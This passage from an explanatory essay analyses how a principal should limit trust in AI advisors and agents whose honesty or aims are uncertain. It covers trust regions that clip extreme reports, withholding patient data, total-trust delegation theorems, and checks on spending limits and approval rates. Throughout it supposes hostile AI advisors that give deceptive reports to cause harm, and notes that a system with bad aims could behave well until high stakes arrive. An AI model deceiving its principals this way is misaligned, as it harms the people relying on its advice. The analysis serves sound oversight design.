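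Alcoa should trust reports between 24 and 76 percent. If the advisor says 60 percent, Alcoa sets aside 60 percent of the tax, but if it says 95 percent, Alcoa sets aside only 76 percent.

The boundary is at 76 percent because that is what a higher report is worth in the worst case. Imagine 1,000 cases. In 900 of them the advisor is honest, and in about 215 of these it reports more than 76 percent, with an average of 88. In the other 100 the advisor is hostile, and it does most damage by giving a high report when its true estimate is below 50 percent. This happens in 50 cases, in which the true estimate averages 25 percent. Over all 265 high reports, the average chance is

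(215 × 0.88 + 50 × 0.25) / 265 ≈ 0.76

The lower boundary follows by symmetry. In general, if the probability of honesty is *α*, the upper boundary in this example is

[1 + *α* − √((1 − *α*)(1 + 2*α*))] / 2*α*

The table gives the trust region for several values, together with Alcoa's expected loss if a dishonest advisor does as much harm as it can. If Alcoa ignores the advisor, its expected loss is 0.25.

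| Chance that the advisor is honest | Trusted reports | Loss with the trust region | Loss if Alcoa believes every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 0.233 | 0.313 |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 0.172 | 0.173 |

At 75 percent, believing everything the advisor says is worse than ignoring it, but the trust region still makes the advisor useful. At 99 percent, the region makes very little difference.

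An advisor that is honest less than half the time is worthless for a yes-or-no question, because a hostile one can cancel out everything an honest one conveys. It can still help when there are more possible answers, because a hostile advisor can't make all the wrong ones look likely at once. If one of ten machine parts is faulty and the advisor knows which, Dworczak and Smolin's theorem implies that its advice has some value whenever the chance of honesty is above 10 percent.

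With only two actions and no information of her own, the principal should usually follow all of the advice or none of it. Suppose a bank approves every application for a certain loan. Averaged over all applications, the good ones earn it $30 and the bad ones lose it $10, for a profit of $20 per application. An honest AI that can tell them apart would raise this to $30 by approving only the good ones, while a hostile one would approve only the bad ones and lose $10. If *α* is the probability that the AI is honest, the bank should follow it when 30*α* − 10(1 − *α*) is more than 20, which requires *α* to be above 75 percent.

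Dworczak and Smolin suggest using the rule in radiology. A hospital could act on a model's moderate estimates of cancer risk as reported, but require a further test or a second doctor's opinion before accepting a near-certain estimate as conclusive.

This model deals with an advisor's aims rather than its competence, but an uninformed advisor can't do more damage than a hostile one. The guarantee therefore still holds if *α* is the chance that the advisor is both honest and competent. In the earlier example with ten guessers for every competent advisor, about half of the advisors that passed the entrance test were guessers, so Alcoa should ignore almost everything an advisor that passed says. After a second pass, only 8 percent were guessers, so Alcoa could trust reports between 22 and 78 percent.

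That is too cautious if the only danger is that some advisors guess. Suppose the other 10 percent of advisors report random figures, spread as evenly as the honest ones. A report of 95 percent should then move Alcoa to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5 percent, not back to 76. Shrinking every report a little towards the default is therefore better against random ignorance, while clipping extreme reports makes sense when somebody might choose them to cause harm.

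### Choosing what information the AI gets

A principal can also limit an AI system by withholding information from it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI choose which patients to treat. She can fix how many patients it treats in each group, since this is easy to check, and she can restrict the data it uses to choose them. She doesn't know whether the AI will try to choose well or badly, so she compares the best and worst cases.

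In the main example, treatment helps four patients in nine and harms the rest. A success counts as +1, a failure as −1 and no treatment as 0. The table applies this example to 900 patients, 400 of whom would benefit. The last column weights the worst case by 5/8 and the best case by 3/8.

| Data the AI may use | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
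| Anything | 400 | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| Anything | 150 | 150 | −150 | −37.5 |
| Nothing that identifies patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting | 150 | 150 | −50 | 25 |

With unrestricted data, every success the AI might add in the best case comes with an equal possible loss in the worst case. Treating fewer patients reduces both but doesn't improve the trade-off. The restriction on data improves it because at least 50 of the 150 patients must then benefit, however badly the AI chooses.

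The restriction lets the AI use data that identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not those who are certain to be harmed. Fudenberg and Liang prove that such a one-sided restriction is best for any group in which treatment usually fails. If treatment usually succeeds, the default is to treat everyone, so the AI may instead learn who is certain to be harmed but not who is certain to benefit.

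A hostile AI that chooses patients could use a list of allergies to find the patients it would hurt most. A hospital could withhold the list from the AI and use it to check the AI's choices, which gives the hospital the benefit of the data without that risk.

Fudenberg and Liang also ask which groups the designer should hand over to the AI first. In their example, treatment succeeds for 44 percent of patients aged 18 to 39, 70 percent of those aged 40 to 75, and 10 percent of older patients. A designer who becomes more worried about the worst case should stop relying on the AI first for the oldest group, then for the middle one, and last for the youngest. Reliance is safest where the success rate is closest to 50 percent, because overriding the default there does the least harm.

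The same order is right if the worry is that the AI is incompetent. For every 100 defaults it overrides, an AI that picks patients at random loses 11 points in the youngest group, 40 in the middle group and 80 in the oldest. In the example with 900 patients, choosing 150 at random would lose about 17 points, a third of the worst case.

The designer has to be sure that no combination of inputs identifies patients with less than a one-in-three chance of success, which is hard because she doesn't know how the inputs relate to success. An AI system might also work out a withheld fact from the data it does get. A cruder limit on the data is more reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) considered a population in which a quarter of patients need treatment. If the AI receives only one attribute that separates 1 percent of patients from the rest, it can cause wrong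 treatment for at most that 1 percent.

### Delegating every decision or only some kinds

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains how much trust a principal needs to hand over all her decisions to an AI. A principal *totally trusts* an AI if, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she also expects that quantity to be at least *t*. The paper cites a theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues (2021) that a principal who shares the AI's aims should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it if and only if she totally trusts it.

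The example has two equally likely states, which we can call rain and dry. The AI puts the chance of rain at 80 percent if it is going to rain and at 10 percent if it is going to be dry. The principal has to bet on rain or dry, winning $1 if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. She expects to break even if she bets on her own and to win $1 if she delegates, because the AI always picks the right side. The AI's probabilities are closer to the truth than hers in both states, and she totally trusts it.

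An AI can be well informed and still not deserve total trust. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the AI says 80 percent before rain and 60 percent before a dry day. Anyone who knows this pattern can tell from the forecast whether it will rain. But if the AI can buy a 55-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains, it will buy one every day and lose 5 cents on average, while the principal would have declined without its help. The principal should ask this AI for forecasts and correct them herself rather than let it place the bets.

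If the AI's aims may also differ from the principal's, delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal would have to agree with the AI's preferences between any two actions once she learned what it believed and valued. I doubt any principal could establish this for a current AI system.

Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less. For example, an AI might forecast a 60 percent chance of rain before rainy days and a 40 percent chance before dry days, and the principal might have to decide only whether to buy rain tickets.

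| Price of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains | Principal decides alone | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | buys, expects 20 cents | always buys, expects 20 cents |
| 50 cents | expects nothing either way | buys only before rain, expects 25 cents |
| 90 cents | declines | always declines |

She never does worse by delegating, even though the AI is badly underconfident. When a ticket costs 90 cents, the AI declines to buy it before rain, though she would have bought it if she had known what the AI's 60 percent forecast meant. But she wouldn't have bought it without the AI either.

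Better information can also make up for different aims, or fail to. In another example, a box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability. If Alice opens it without further information, she expects $2. Bob can first rule out one of the amounts that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her aims, she could expect $2.33 by delegating to him. But he acts as if each amount were $4 higher or $3 lower than it is for her, with equal probability, and this reduces her expected payoff to $1.92. She should decide for herself. (The published scores show a wider gap because they leave out some of Bob's gains.)

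Herrmann and colleagues add a third factor, *reach*, meaning the decisions an agent is in a position to make. An AI agent that can search thousands of suppliers may find a better deal than a wiser human who knows three. In their example, Alice has access to three boxes and expects an average of 67 cents per box. Bob makes decisions exactly as she does, but he has access to five boxes and expects $1.90. Alice would gain by delegating to him even if he charged her a dollar. Greater reach can also do harm, because an agent with access to more suppliers has more ways to spend the money badly.

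This framework covers both competence and aims, so it applies directly to AI advisors. To use it, the principal must assign probabilities to the AI's possible beliefs and aims, and she may have little evidence for these when the system is new.

### Telling whether the limits are too loose or too tight

The examples suggest a way to check whether a spending limit is set correctly. With the best limit of $80,000, the agent hits the limit on every order whose right amount is between $60,000 and $100,000, and these amounts also average $80,000. So the company can take a random sample of orders that hit the limit and work out what it should have spent on each. If the average is $90,000, the limit is too tight, and if it is $70,000, the limit is too loose.

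The same check works for advice. Alcoa's boundary of 76 percent assumes that events the advisor rates above 76 percent will happen 76 percent of the time on average. The boundary has been too strict if they happen 88 percent of the time over many cases, as they would with an honest advisor, and too lenient if they happen only 60 percent of the time. In the treatment example, the hospital can compare the success rate among the AI's patients with the group's 44 percent. A lower rate over many patients means that the AI's choices are worse than random ones from a lottery.

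A good record justifies looser limits for similar decisions. It is weaker evidence about decisions with much higher stakes, because a system with bad aims could behave well until it faces one.

The rate at which people approve an AI's requests is a poor measure of whether its permissions are set correctly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic thinks most of these are probably for safe, routine commands, but also sees a sign that reviewing has become a habit. A high approval rate could mean that the limits are too tight and waste people's time on harmless requests, or that people approve requests without reading them, so the limits restrict the AI less than they appear to. A company can find out which by inserting a few requests that a careful reviewer would refuse.

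A low number of overrides is also ambiguous, because people may fail to catch an AI's mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. It's better to check whether overrides improve results. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studied college advisers who could depart from an algorithm's assessment of which students needed help, and found suggestive evidence that the advisers' judgement improved student outcomes. An AI has too much say if human changes to its decisions improve results, and may have too little if those changes make results worse.

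People also adjust limits as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often. This could be a better use of their attention if they notice problems in time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that trust in automation can also collapse after a single unexpected error, which would lead people to set tighter limits than the overall record justifies.

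When mistakes do little harm, the principal can experiment. Herrmann and colleagues describe a procedure that sometimes delegates a decision and sometimes doesn't, and shifts towards whichever has worked better. In their preliminary simulations, it settled on the right choice. A company could do this with small orders by letting the agent exceed its limit on a random few and comparing the results, but it couldn't safely do the same with a merger.
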